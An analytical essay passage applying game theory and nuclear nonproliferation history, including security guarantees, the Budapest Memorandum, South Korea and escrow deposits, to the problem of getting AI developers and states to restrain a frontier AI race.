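Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that the reasoning behind Plan C amounts in practice to open American jingoism, since both conclude that "we are the good guys" and should therefore accelerate. He would judge a rule by what happens when everybody follows it. If several companies each consider themselves the careful one, then under Plan C all of them should race. This is a serious problem for the plan, although the objection doesn't settle how a company should respond to a rival that will race regardless.

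Mowshowitz accepts Alexander's point that a global pause may well fail, and agrees that somebody should prepare for that. But he thinks reasonable forms of unilateral stopping would probably help even Plan C. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) adds that Anthropic's racing induces others to race. If so, the usual calculation overstates what a developer would lose by stopping alone, because it treats the rival's speed as fixed. The two sides would mainly need to know how strong this effect is, and no leading developer has stopped for long enough to measure it.

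### Unreliable promises and false alarms

An easy exit raises S, but it can also lower the rival's confidence. Suppose an exit clause cuts exposure from four months to two, which lowers the confidence threshold in the timing model from 73 to 47 percent. If each side was 80 percent sure of the other and the clause reduces this to 50 percent, restraint is still worth choosing, but by a narrower margin than before. If the clause reduces confidence to 45 percent, restraint is no longer worth choosing, although it would have been without the clause.

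A right to leave at any time mostly weakens the promise, but a right to leave only if the rival races gives the rival a reason to hold back, because cheating would bring the other side back into the race. This conditional right lowers T as well as raising S, provided the rival can tell what would trigger it.

But a trigger can go off by mistake. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about two weeks after announcing its first halt. The release didn't break OpenAI's promise, but a nervous competitor could easily have read it as cheating. If two developers had each promised to stop only while the other did, one such misreading could have led both to resume.

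If each side has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm every month, and any alarm ends the agreement, joint restraint has only a 29 percent chance of surviving a year. If each side instead waits a month for a second, independent warning with the same error rate, that chance rises to 94 percent. However, the extra month lengthens exposure from two months to three and raises the confidence threshold from 47 to 62 percent. Better monitoring would improve both the chance of survival and the threshold, but a different exit clause can improve one only by worsening the other.

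A proportionate response to suspected cheating does less damage if the suspicion is mistaken. A developer could first demand an inspection, then raise its own limit on research computing slightly, and return to full speed only if the evidence proved sound. Like the escalator clause of 1930, this approach preserves part of the agreement so that it can be repaired. Pledges that take effect only once enough rivals sign mean that no developer has to start alone, but they need similar rules for what happens afterwards.

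A government can also decline to use an exit it has reserved. In July 1993 President Clinton extended the American moratorium on nuclear tests and warned that if another country tested, he would order preparations to resume testing. China tested that October. Clinton ordered the preparations, but the United States did not test. He extended the moratorium again the following March.

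## Security guarantees from allies

A state that gives up a weapon can also rely on another state's. The United States has promised to defend more than 30 allies, partly to persuade them not to build nuclear weapons. This promise raises S in the payoffs used earlier, because an ally without nuclear weapons is in less danger from enemies that have them if the United States would fight on its side. The ally also doesn't have to pay for a large reserve, but it can't force the United States to keep its promise.

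### How doubt shrinks a guarantee

The earlier minimums for an outside payment, 5 for joint restraint to be risk dominant and 8 for restraint to be best whatever the rival does, assume that the payment is certain. If a state thinks the protector will keep its word with probability b, a guarantee of size g is worth b × g to it, so g must exceed 5/b for joint restraint to be risk dominant. At a probability of 50 percent, the guarantee must exceed 10.

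| Belief that the protector will pay | Joint restraint is risk dominant if g exceeds | Restraint is best whatever the rival does if g exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 8 |
| 80% | 6.25 | 10 |
| 50% | 10 | 16 |
| 25% | 20 | 32 |

A protector can't always make up for a state's doubt by promising more. A guarantee of 8 leaves an exploited state as well off as if both sides had raced, and a guarantee of 14 leaves it as well off as if the rival had never cheated. It's hard to imagine a protector offering more than 14, so a state that puts its chance of being rescued below about 36 percent (5/14) probably can't get a large enough guarantee. If the protector can offer only 8, the state has to be at least 63 percent sure of rescue. The protector also has to give up more to keep a larger promise, which is a reason to believe it less.

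Threats against the racer can work at much lower credibility than promises to the victim. Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary in the 1960s, said that it took only 5 percent credibility of American retaliation to deter the Russians, but 95 percent to reassure the Europeans. Suppose retaliation would do 100 units of harm to a racer. If the racer thinks there is a 5 percent chance of it, its T falls by 5 and its confidence threshold falls from 73 to 50 percent. A promise to give the victim 8 units is worth only 0.4 if the victim thinks there is a 5 percent chance it will be kept. But nuclear retaliation, though believable as a response to an invasion, is hardly believable as a response to a training run.

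### Did protection stop allies from building the bomb?

Statistical studies disagree about which kinds of protection discourage allies from seeking nuclear weapons. In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2013), Bleek and Lorber found that guarantees significantly reduce a country's tendency to seek them. In *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation* (2014), Dan Reiter looked at three kinds of commitment separately. He found strong evidence that a protector's nuclear weapons on an ally's soil reduce the ally's motive to build its own, very limited evidence that alliances do, and no evidence that foreign troops do.

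Deterring an enemy seems to work differently from reassuring an ally. Fuhrmann and his fellow political scientist Todd Sechser reported for the LSE (2014) that public alliance commitments prevent attacks more effectively than nuclear weapons stationed abroad. The two findings fit Healey's remark, since a treaty may be enough to deter an attacker even when the ally wants a more visible commitment.

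None of these studies can easily isolate the effect of a security guarantee. The United States tends to protect countries in danger, which have the most reason to want a bomb, so guarantees may look less effective than they are. It may also have stationed nuclear weapons mainly with close allies that would not have sought their own anyway, which would make stationing look more effective than it is.

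The raw record isn't very reassuring. In *Article Review 50*, Miller (2016) cites a count by the political scientist Gene Gerzhoy that 12 of the 27 countries under American protection during the Cold War explored or pursued nuclear weapons. The 12 included Britain and France, which built them.

Monteiro and Debs, in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (2014), explain the pattern by asking whether a country both wants the bomb and has the opportunity to build it. A weak country without a strong ally wants the bomb but can't finish it safely, while one with a reliable ally could finish it but no longer wants it. The countries with both the desire and the opportunity are powerful ones, and weak ones whose allies protect some of their key interests but not others.

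West Germany is hard to fit into this explanation. It shared its one serious enemy, the Soviet Union, with the United States, which gave it a formal treaty, hundreds of thousands of troops and even physical access to American nuclear weapons. Miller points out that West Germany, if any country, should have felt safe enough not to want a bomb, but its leaders were interested anyway.

Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues that protection alone could never have persuaded West Germany to give up its nuclear ambitions, because no ally can be sure that its protector will still be committed in ten or twenty years. On this account, West Germany gave them up because the United States threatened to abandon it if it acquired nuclear weapons and promised to stay if it didn't. It is less clear how much reassurance the promise requires. Miller notes that West German interest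 in nuclear weapons revived after President Johnson dropped a plan for a jointly controlled NATO nuclear force.

Unlike a simple guarantee, the threat of abandonment lowers an ally's payoff from racing. If the ally would lose protection worth a units by arming, that payoff falls by a whether or not its rival races. Its confidence threshold becomes (8 − a)/11, which drops below 50 percent once a exceeds 2.5. This value is half the necessary outside payment and equal to the necessary deposit, because the alliance works as a deposit that the ally forfeits by arming. The threat can also work in the prisoner's dilemma, where compensation alone cannot.

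### South Korea in the 1970s

South Korea's experience is a test of both parts of this argument. In January 1968 North Korean commandos tried to kill its president, Park Chung Hee, and days later North Korea seized an American spy ship. The American government concentrated on getting the crew back. In 1969 President Nixon said that Asian allies should provide most of the soldiers for their own defence, and by 1971 he had withdrawn about 20,000 of the more than 60,000 American troops in South Korea. Park then started a secret nuclear weapons programme.

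Baillie (2018) blames mixed American signals for that decision, and argues that allies judge a guarantee by the protector's capability, interests and resolve. The United States kept hundreds of nuclear weapons in South Korea at the time, so its capability was not in doubt, but Park doubted its resolve. Suppose that full American protection was worth 8 units. If Park were 80 percent confident of receiving it, the guarantee would be worth 6.4 units, enough to make restraint the safer choice. If the withdrawal reduced his confidence to 50 percent, the guarantee would be worth only 4 units, which is not enough, even though the United States had not broken any promise.

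American officials then warned South Korea that buying the French reprocessing plant would put the alliance and the wider relationship at risk, and they threatened to hold back finance for a power reactor. South Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 and cancelled the purchase in January 1976. President Carter's plan to withdraw all American ground troops revived the country's interest in nuclear weapons a year later. Carter suspended the withdrawal in 1979, and Park's successor ended the weapons work in the early 1980s.

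Bleek and Lorber use South Korea as a case in which guarantees reduced the demand for a bomb, but Ladha (2017), in *In the Shadow of the Umbrella*, lists it with Japan and Taiwan as an exception to the usual success of guarantees, because all three moved some way towards a bomb under American protection. The case fits Gerzhoy's argument best, because South Korea's interest in a bomb rose when protection seemed to weaken, but the reprocessing deal ended under pressure. Since the United States threatened and reassured South Korea in the same few years, the case can't show whether either would have worked alone.

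Narang (2014) argues in *When Nuclear Umbrellas Work* that allies believe a guarantee more when its terms are precise, when it is tied to other issues, and when the two armed forces have joint institutions. The United States and South Korea set up a joint command in 1978. About 28,500 American troops are spread across many bases in South Korea and would be involved in any new war there, according to Lind and Press (2025). Their presence makes it much harder for an American president to stay out.

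### Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum

Ukraine gave up nuclear weapons for a much weaker promise. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were on Ukrainian territory, although Russia controlled the launch codes. When Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain signed a memorandum with it in Budapest. The three countries promised to respect Ukraine's borders, not to attack it or coerce it economically, and to consult if a dispute arose. They also promised to ask the UN Security Council to help if Ukraine suffered aggression involving nuclear weapons, but Russia has a veto there. The last warheads left for Russia in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

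American negotiators had insisted on calling these promises "assurances". To them, a guarantee meant a commitment to fight, like the one the United States gives its NATO allies, while an assurance meant a promise of good behaviour and diplomatic support. Ukrainian and Russian use the same word for both. In the game, Russia's assurance that it would not exploit Ukraine was only a reason to think restraint likely (a higher p), and it became worthless once Russia changed its mind. A guarantee raises S because it applies when the other side cheats, but Ukraine had almost no protection of that kind.

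Western countries have nevertheless sent Ukraine well over $200 billion in aid since 2022. The aid raised S only after Russia had invaded, and because nobody had promised it in 1994, it did little to lower Russia's expected gain from attacking. A protector that intends to help can deter more for the same money by committing in advance.

Whether Ukraine should have kept the weapons is a separate question. It would have had to take control of warheads that it couldn't launch and had little experience of maintaining, against the wishes of both Russia and the United States, while its economy was collapsing. In return for giving them up, it also got Russian fuel for its power reactors and American money for dismantling missiles. The stronger criticism of the deal is that Ukraine permanently gave up its bargaining power in exchange for promises that the other signatories could break later.

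### What allies have concluded since

Countries near Russia have concluded that a guarantee is worth far more than an assurance. Finland joined NATO in 2023 and Sweden in 2024, ending long traditions of staying out of alliances. In the peace talks of 2025, Ukraine asked for legally binding guarantees instead of another memorandum. But even NATO's treaty leaves room for doubt, because it obliges each member to take only "such action as it deems necessary" when another is attacked.

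That doubt has grown. According to Dalton (2026), in *"Friendly" Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents*, many American allies no longer regard the United States as a reliable protector, and Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea, Sweden and Ukraine now have some public debate about nuclear weapons. Dalton quotes Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, who predicted in January 2026 that "allies will diversify to hedge against uncertainty".

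European protection would have the same weakness as American protection. Britain and France agreed in July 2025 to coordinate their nuclear forces and declared that both would respond to any extreme threat to Europe. But in *Deterrence* (2025), a study from the German armed forces' university in Munich, Metis asks whether France would risk its existence for Berlin, Warsaw or Riga. France has about 290 warheads, all of them strategic. Metis argues that a believable French guarantee would also need battlefield nuclear weapons, so that France could respond without starting an all-out nuclear war.

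Doubts about an American guarantee may not be enough to make allies seek nuclear weapons. A survey conducted between November 2023 and March 2024 asked 110 foreign policy officials and experts in 16 European NATO countries how much they would support their country acquiring nuclear weapons, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 1.9. It rose to 2.35 if the United States abandoned its allies outright, but only to 2.18 if it threatened to do so unless they spent more on defence. Most respondents named the American alliance as the main reason their government wasn't seeking nuclear weapons. The survey supports Gerzhoy's view that a conditional threat does less harm than a loss of commitment, although hypothetical answers given before Trump's second term may understate how allies would react to an actual threat or abandonment.

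Dalton thinks arming would make allies less safe. Arming would take years, and a country might remain vulnerable to preventive action until it had at least 100 weapons that could survive an attack. China has already punished South Korea and Japan economically over much smaller disputes.

#### Using latent capacity to get a firmer promise

An ally that could build a nuclear bomb can use that capacity to bargain for a stronger commitment, as Spain tried in 1973. Phillips argues in *Securing guarantees* that steps towards a bomb can strengthen a great power's commitment to the country taking them. In January 2023 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, said his country might build nuclear weapons if the threat from North Korea grew. That April the United States agreed to consult South Korea regularly on nuclear planning and to send a nuclear-armed submarine to visit, and South Korea restated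 its promise not to build a bomb. North Korea's growing arsenal was already a reason for closer cooperation, so Yoon's remark may only have sped up the agreement.

In November 2025 the United States also agreed to support a process that would lead to South Korea enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel for civilian purposes. If that happens, South Korea will be better insured against abandonment and have more bargaining power, provided it can still reassure its neighbours, as Fuhrmann's condition requires.

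### What an AI guarantee would contain

Suppose a country such as Britain or South Korea agreed not to develop frontier AI. If others raced to build it, that country might have to rely on worse systems, defend itself against attacks by better ones, and lose most of the profits to other countries. An ally could offer help with each of these problems.

Access to the protector's models and chips would be the easiest to provide. It would also be useful while everyone kept the agreement, so it would raise R as well as S. But a protector can cut off access to a model within minutes. Chips in the ally's own data centres are much harder to take back, and might reassure the ally more than a treaty does, as Reiter found with nuclear weapons.

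Access to American chips can be unreliable, even for allies. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that sorted countries into tiers with different access to advanced chips, and the Trump administration scrapped it in May, before companies had to comply. The rule had left Poland out of the top tier, although the United States had promised to defend it as a NATO ally. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended a new version with better terms for India, Israel and Poland, and the use of chips as leverage. In another article, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that careless deals could hand control of a strategic technology to countries that share only some American interests. That concern is sensible for the United States, but chip access is worth less as a guarantee if the protector uses it to win other concessions, because doing so implies a threat to withdraw it.

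A guarantee to defend against AI-enabled attack would look more like an ordinary alliance. NATO has said since 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger its defence clause. But an ally has to prove who attacked it, and an automated attack might be over before the other members had met. Narang's findings suggest defining beforehand which attacks would trigger the guarantee and placing the protector's specialists inside the ally's networks, so that they would be involved from the start of an attack.

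The protector's promise to share the gains from AI is the hardest to believe, because the ally would have no way to enforce it if AI gave the protector a decisive advantage.

### Technology in exchange for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) offers a way around that problem. It models a race between a leader and a laggard in which research brings benefits along the way, some new technologies harm both sides, and whoever reaches the final milestone first gains a great deal. The leader could pay the laggard to stay out. But the leader would have no reason to keep paying once the laggard had fallen too far behind to compete, and a laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal. A single large payment at the start also fails, because the laggard could take the money and race.

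Sharing technology works better because it keeps the laggard close enough to race again, in effect maintaining its reserve. The laggard gives up one dangerous line of research in return for the leader's other discoveries, and the leader keeps sharing because it doesn't want the laggard back in the race. Stafford and Trager show that such deals can hold even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly. But when the prize for coming first is large, they hold only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small. A leader that is far ahead has little to fear from the laggard, while a laggard that is almost level presumably has too good a chance of winning to accept a deal.

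Their model for this is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries get help with civilian nuclear power in return for not building bombs. They think this help was an important reason Egypt and Ukraine gave up the nuclear option. If so, Ukraine shows that access to technology can persuade a country to give up weapons without protecting it from attack. Some critics also think civilian help has spread the means of making weapons. This problem would probably be worse in AI, where it's harder to separate useful discoveries from dangerous ones.

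Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would use chips instead of discoveries. A country could import advanced AI chips only if an international agency had certified the country's regulation of frontier AI. The agreement would begin with a registry that gives each chip a unique number, then add random audits and security features built into the chips. Belfield thinks AI may suit this approach better than nuclear technology. Each controlled nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

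This gives countries a good reason to join and a penalty for leaving. Unlike MIRI's draft agreement, it allows frontier training to continue, and the United States and its allies could do that training in a joint project. An ally with a real share in the project would be less exposed than one with only a promise of access. But Belfield assumes that progress will still depend mainly on computing power, and he expects the institutions to take years or decades to build.

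### Free riding and dependence

Protection can make an ally careless, because its protector will bear some of the consequences. Dalton gives the example of Yoon, then South Korea's president, who in 2024 sent drones over North Korea's capital in the hope of provoking a response that would let him declare martial law. A war would have involved American troops. With AI, a protected country might neglect its own cyber defences or leave others to watch for cheating.

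Insurers deal with this problem by covering only part of a loss, and a protector could do the same. In the standard example, a fully believed guarantee of 6 makes joint restraint the safer choice but still leaves an exploited state 2 units worse off than in a joint race, so the state would still want to catch cheating early. If several protectors share a guarantee, each may free ride by expecting another to honor it, which gives the ally less reason to believe any of them.

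The opposite danger is that the ally becomes too dependent. The more it needs protection, the more effective a threat to abandon it becomes, whether the protector wants to prevent an arms race or win a trade dispute. Allies may also fear that the protector will drag them into its own conflicts. In a survey experiment in Britain, credible American nuclear guarantees increased both this fear and support for spending more on British nuclear weapons.

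Another problem with an AI guarantee is that the protector may be the one racing. An American promise can't protect Britain from the consequences of an American race. But some allies could lower the protector's own T by threatening to withhold chips or the machines that make them. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips.

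### The United States and China have no protector

Neither the United States nor China can get an outside guarantee against losing the AI race, because no other country is strong enough to rescue the loser. An AI company is in a better position, because its government could promise to buy its products during a pause or to impose the same pause on its domestic rivals.

One possible substitute is punishing a country that races ahead. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (October 2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that China won't accept a slowdown that keeps it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a deal that binds both countries. Cutting off chips is the most direct way to throttle a rival, and wider trade restrictions could add pressure.

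A penalty of k on a country that races alone lowers its T by k. In the stag hunt, k has to exceed 5 to make joint restraint the safer choice for that country. This is twice the deposit needed, because the victim receives a forfeited deposit but not the penalty. In the prisoner's dilemma, k has to exceed 2 for joint restraint to be stable and 10 for it to be risk dominant. If the rival sees only a 50 percent chance that the penalty will be imposed, the penalty has to be twice as large. An ordinary trade penalty leaves the victim's S at −4, but one that slows the rival's AI work also raises S, because the victim falls behind more slowly.

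Chip controls have slowed Chinese developers somewhat. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that the controls raised the cost and uncertainty of AI development in China, but developers adapted. DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models with the H800, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the US controls.

The bigger weakness is that China can retaliate. CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) describes how the two countries rapidly escalated their trade and technology restrictions in 2025, then negotiated to roll them back. Afterwards, the Trump administration chose not to answer Chinese cyberespionage with new export controls because it feared upsetting the truce. China's restrictions on rare earth minerals and the collapse of American soybean sales, both described in ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*, had made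 the cost of a trade war obvious. China knows that a government unwilling to risk the truce over espionage may also be unwilling to risk it over a suspicious training run.

The United States and China have since made further agreements. In September 2026 they extended the truce by two months beyond its November 10 expiry date, according to The National's *China and US agree to tariff cuts on $30 billion in goods* (2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House said that China would buy at least 10 million tons of American coal. If the United States gives up its controls in exchange for sales like these, it can't use them again to slow the race. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, describes American policy as still undecided between making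 deals with China and enforcing the controls strictly.

Pressure could also make China race harder. *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Sun, 2026) argues that tighter controls strengthen China's drive for AI by deepening the dependence that motivates it. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, Chinese experts already saw the American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to contain China. A threat works only if the other side believes that holding back will spare it punishment, and that is hard for China to believe when the controls began long before anyone proposed a slowdown.

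Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed that the two countries explore sharing AI research, which is closer to Stafford and Trager's bargain. The Council on Foreign Relations published a more sceptical article, whose author doubts that China would make and keep serious safety commitments, and favours narrow talks alongside maximum pressure. The United States could combine the two approaches by offering to loosen its controls in return for verified restraint. Joint restraint would then be worth more to China, but any chips China received would shorten its breakout time if the deal collapsed.

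## Deposits and escrow that pay the exploited side

The United States and China have no protector, but each could put something of value, such as money or chips, into escrow before restraint begins. This avoids one weakness of a threatened trade penalty, because a country that races has already handed over its deposit and the other doesn't have to be willing to impose a penalty.

### From deposit to payment

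Suppose two AI companies agree to train no model above a certain size for a year. Each deposits $20 billion with a bank in a country that neither can easily pressure. The contract defines a breach, lets inspectors into both companies' data centres, and gives a panel 30 days to rule on any accusation. If the panel finds that one company broke the agreement, the bank pays that company's deposit to the other. If the year ends without a breach, both get their money back.

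Gerber and Wichardt (2009), in *Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions*, designed a similar scheme for problems such as climate change, where no world government can fine a country that breaks its word. Every player pays a deposit before anyone contributes. If anyone refuses, the holder returns all the deposits and nobody is committed. If everyone pays, only players who then contribute their share get their deposits back. The deposit has to exceed what a player would save by not contributing.

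Deposits are attractive because the holder needs very little power. An earlier version, *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions* (Gerber and Wichardt, 2007), points out that refusing to return money is far easier than collecting a fine. The holder can also leave it to the players to prove that they kept their promises. That is reasonable when the promise is to build or pay for something, but an AI developer would have to prove that it had no secret training run, which is much harder.

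Hostile governments have made an escrow work at least once. In January 1981 the United States moved nearly $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an escrow account at the Bank of England. The bank released most of the money once Algeria certified that the 52 American hostages had left Iran. A second account, at a Dutch bank, paid Americans who won claims against Iran. Iran had promised to top up that account whenever it fell below $500 million, but stopped doing so in the 1990s, so the money already deposited proved more reliable than the promise to add more. The condition for releasing the money in the first account was unusually easy to verify, since anyone could see whether the hostages had left.

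### Hostages in trade

In the economic theory of such pledges, a "hostage" is anything a party stands to lose by breaking its word. Oliver Williamson's *Credible Commitments* (1983) studied companies that make specialized investments they can't easily reverse. A supplier that builds a factory for one customer is in trouble if the customer leaves, but the customer can reassure the supplier by putting something of its own at risk. Williamson contrasted such commitments, which both sides make to protect a relationship, with threats, which one side makes to gain an advantage.

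Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, shows what a hostage can do through the example of an employer who pays to train a new employee. The employee could sign a contract to repay the cost if he leaves early, which would give him a reason to stay and compensate the employer if he left. If he instead bought a house near the office, leaving would cost him a lot, but the employer would get nothing. The house could still reassure the employer, because someone who expected to leave soon would be less likely to buy it.

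The house has one advantage over the contract, because the employer has no reason to seize it. If a pledge would be useful to a victim, the side that stands to receive it has a reason to steal it or to win it with a false accusation. If each side holds something belonging to the other, both have a reason to behave, but neither pledge is in neutral hands.

Raub also finds that a pledge can be too large. An employee who might lose it through bad luck, such as illness, will agree to it only if the expected loss is smaller than his gain from the job. An honest AI developer would have the same worry about losing its deposit to a mistaken ruling.

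### Missed breaches and false alarms

With perfect detection, a deposit of more than 2.5 makes joint restraint risk dominant in the standard stag hunt. If the holder instead catches a racer with probability q, a lone racer who posted a deposit of d loses only qd on average, and the victim receives the same amount. A side that races by mistake then loses 3 + qd and a side that restrains by mistake loses 8 − qd, so joint restraint is risk dominant when d exceeds 2.5/q.

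| Chance of catching a racer | T = 7: risk dominant if d exceeds | T = 12: stable if d exceeds | T = 12: risk dominant if d exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5 | 2 | 5 |
| 80% | 3.1 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 50% | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| 25% | 10 | 8 | 20 |

The holder can also mistakenly rule against a developer that restrained. If the chance of this is f, the minimum deposit becomes 2.5/(q − f). For example, if the holder catches half of all racers and wrongly rules against a tenth of restrainers, the minimum deposit is 6.25. If the holder ruled against restrainers as often as racers, no deposit would be large enough.

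The contract also has to specify who receives a forfeited deposit. Suppose the deposit is 10, the error rates are the same, and the holder applies its test to both developers whatever they do.

| | Forfeits go to the other developer | Forfeits go to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain (R) | 10 | 9 |
| One races alone (T) | 3 | 2 |
| Both race (P) | 4 | −1 |
| One restrains alone (S) | 0 | −5 |
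| Confidence threshold | 36% | 36% |

The thresholds are the same because racing changes only a developer's chance of losing its own deposit, not what it receives from its rival's. But the payoffs are very different. If forfeited deposits go to an outsider, false alarms cost each developer 1 unit on average even when both restrain, and an exploited developer ends up at −5 instead of 0. If they go to the other developer, false alarms cancel out on average.

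In the outsider version, both developers also lose their deposits if both race, which seems unfair to a developer that raced only because its rival did. If the holder returned the deposits in that case, the threshold would rise to 56 percent.

Paying the other developer makes accusations profitable. A developer that got its rival wrongly condemned would gain 10, as much as the whole payoff from joint restraint. If the money went instead to an outsider, such as a charity, the recipient would find it harder to plant evidence or lobby the inspectors. The contract could also give the victim enough to cover its loss and the outsider the rest.

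Averages also hide a lot of risk. If the holder tests each restrainer ten times, with a 10 percent chance of wrongly condemning it each time, a developer that never cheats has a 65 percent chance of losing at least one deposit. A developer that loses a deposit this way may not wait for its rival to have the same bad luck.

*Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, 2015) models long-running agreements in which players sometimes defect by accident. Players took revenge for the rest of the agreement if there were no apologies, but agreements survived even frequent mistakes when apologies were costly enough to be sincere. A company that accidentally exceeded a limit on AI development could apologise by paying the other company a modest sum from its deposit, and both would keep to the limit afterwards.

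### What the experiments found

In 1999 the economists James Andreoni and Hal Varian published the first experiment on binding payments in a prisoner's dilemma. Before choosing, each player could offer to pay the other for cooperating. *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Charness, Fréchette and Qin, 2005) reports that cooperation rose from 26 to 50 percent.

If two players promise each other equal rewards for cooperating, the payoffs are the same as with an escrow. When both cooperate, the payments cancel out. When only one does, the defector pays the victim and gets nothing back.

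Charness and colleagues ran their own version with 144 participants, who each played 25 rounds of one of three prisoner's dilemmas. Players cooperated 43 to 68 percent of the time when payments were allowed, compared with 11 to 18 percent without them. This was a harder test than Andreoni and Varian's, in which the right payments made cooperation the best choice whatever the other player did. In this version, payments only turned the game into something like a stag hunt, where cooperating is the best choice only if the other player is likely enough to cooperate too. In one of the paper's examples, payments of 12 and 16 give both players a confidence threshold of exactly 50 percent. Players cooperated most often when the two payments were equal, which is a point in favour of equal deposits.

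Andreoni (2005), in *Trust, Reciprocity, and Contract Enforcement*, tested what happens when nobody enforces the promise to compensate. His 160 subjects played ten rounds as buyers or sellers, with a new partner each time. The buyer and seller each started a round with 100 cents. The buyer could send any amount to the seller, who received three times as much and could return any part of it. Under a "satisfaction guarantee", an unhappy buyer could cancel the deal and return both players to 100 cents.

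| | Average sent by buyers | Returned per cent sent |
|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | 45 | 0.80 |
| Compulsory, enforced guarantee | 72 | 1.52 |
| Seller may offer an enforced guarantee | 64 | 1.20 |
| Seller may offer an unenforced guarantee | 50 | 1.16 |

When the experimenter enforced guarantees but let sellers choose whether to offer one, buyers sent 82 cents to sellers who did and only 15 cents to sellers who didn't. Refusing to offer an enforced guarantee made a seller look dishonest. Sellers offered unenforced guarantees just as often, but honoured only 7 of 40 refund requests. Buyers noticed, and sent little more than they did when no guarantee existed.

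Sellers who could offer an unenforced guarantee still returned more than sellers in the game without guarantees, so making a promise seems to have changed their behaviour. But buyers didn't trust them enough to benefit. An escrow therefore has a clear advantage over a promise to pay later for a developer that is afraid to go first.

These experiments support the basic mechanism well. They are much weaker evidence about AI, because the sums were small, the experimenter held the money, and nobody could hide a choice. Cooperation was also far from universal, even though enforcement was perfect.

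#### Models of compensation

In *Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (2013), Han, Pereira and colleagues simulated a population in which some players propose a deal before each prisoner's dilemma. The proposer pays to arrange it, and a partner who accepts and then defects owes compensation. Proposers spread when the compensation roughly covers the cost of cooperating plus the cost of arranging the deal. Raising the compensation further makes little difference. The arrangement cost matters more, and must stay below about two-thirds of the net benefit of cooperation. If the partners share this cost, the limit is three times as high. If defectors pay only some of the time, the compensation has to rise in proportion, as in the 2.5/q rule.

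In this model, a proposer whose offer is refused can leave without playing. An AI developer doesn't have that option when a rival refuses to make a deposit, because the rival's AI will affect the developer anyway.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) deals with this by letting developers race when a rival refuses to commit. It uses the model of safe and unsafe development described earlier. A developer that commits to safety and then cheats loses speed, but nobody receives any money. In one of the paper's main cases, the cheater's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5, and the developer that punishes it slows from 1 to 0.7.

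Within the dilemma zone, where safety is better for everyone but unsafe developers tend to win, these commitments produced more safety than punishment alone. They also did less harm when the danger was low and speed benefited everyone, because developers that had promised nothing could go fast without a penalty. But the model assumes that someone can slow down a developer that breaks its commitment, and taking its chips would do that while taking its cash might not.

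Weaker evidence comes from machine learning. In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021), Wang, Beliaev and colleagues trained pairs of programs to play a stag hunt by trial and error. Each program gained 2 units when both hunted and 1 when it foraged, but lost units when it hunted alone. In half the tests, the programs could also give each other 10 units. The researchers ran each version 1,024 times.

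| Payoff for hunting alone | Confidence threshold | Joint hunting without gifts | Joint hunting with gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 75% | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| −6 | 88% | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| −10 | 92% | 0% | 19.0% |

Gifts helped most when hunting alone brought the largest loss, as one would expect if they reduced that loss. But about four out of five pairs still ended up foraging. With four programs, gifts raised joint hunting only from 5.1 to 7.4 percent. The gifts were also unconditional, and a selfish player always does better by keeping its money, so the programs had no lasting incentive to give them. A deposit is much stronger because its owner can't take it back after racing.

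### What AI developers and states could pledge

#### Cash and shares

Cash is the simplest pledge for a company, but a leading developer may need it for chips and salaries. Governments can pledge more. China already holds several hundred billion dollars of US government debt, which the United States could refuse to repay if China raced. The debt would work somewhat like a deposit, but no neutral party would hold it, and China has no equally large claim to withhold if the United States raced.

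Two developers could instead swap shares, so that one racing alone would have to share its winnings with the other. If each owned a fraction s of the other, then in the standard game the lone racer's payoff T would fall to 7 − 11s and the lone restrainer's payoff S would rise to −4 + 11s. Joint restraint is then risk dominant once each owns more than 23 percent of the other. In the prisoner's dilemma with T = 12, joint restraint is stable when each owns more than 12.5 percent and risk dominant above 31 percent.

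The great advantage of shares is that nobody has to prove cheating, because the victim benefits from the racer's success whether or not the racer won honestly. Unlike a fixed cash deposit, shares also rise in value with the prize. But the calculation assumes shareholders can divide every payoff, and shares would not help a country whose security depended on the race.

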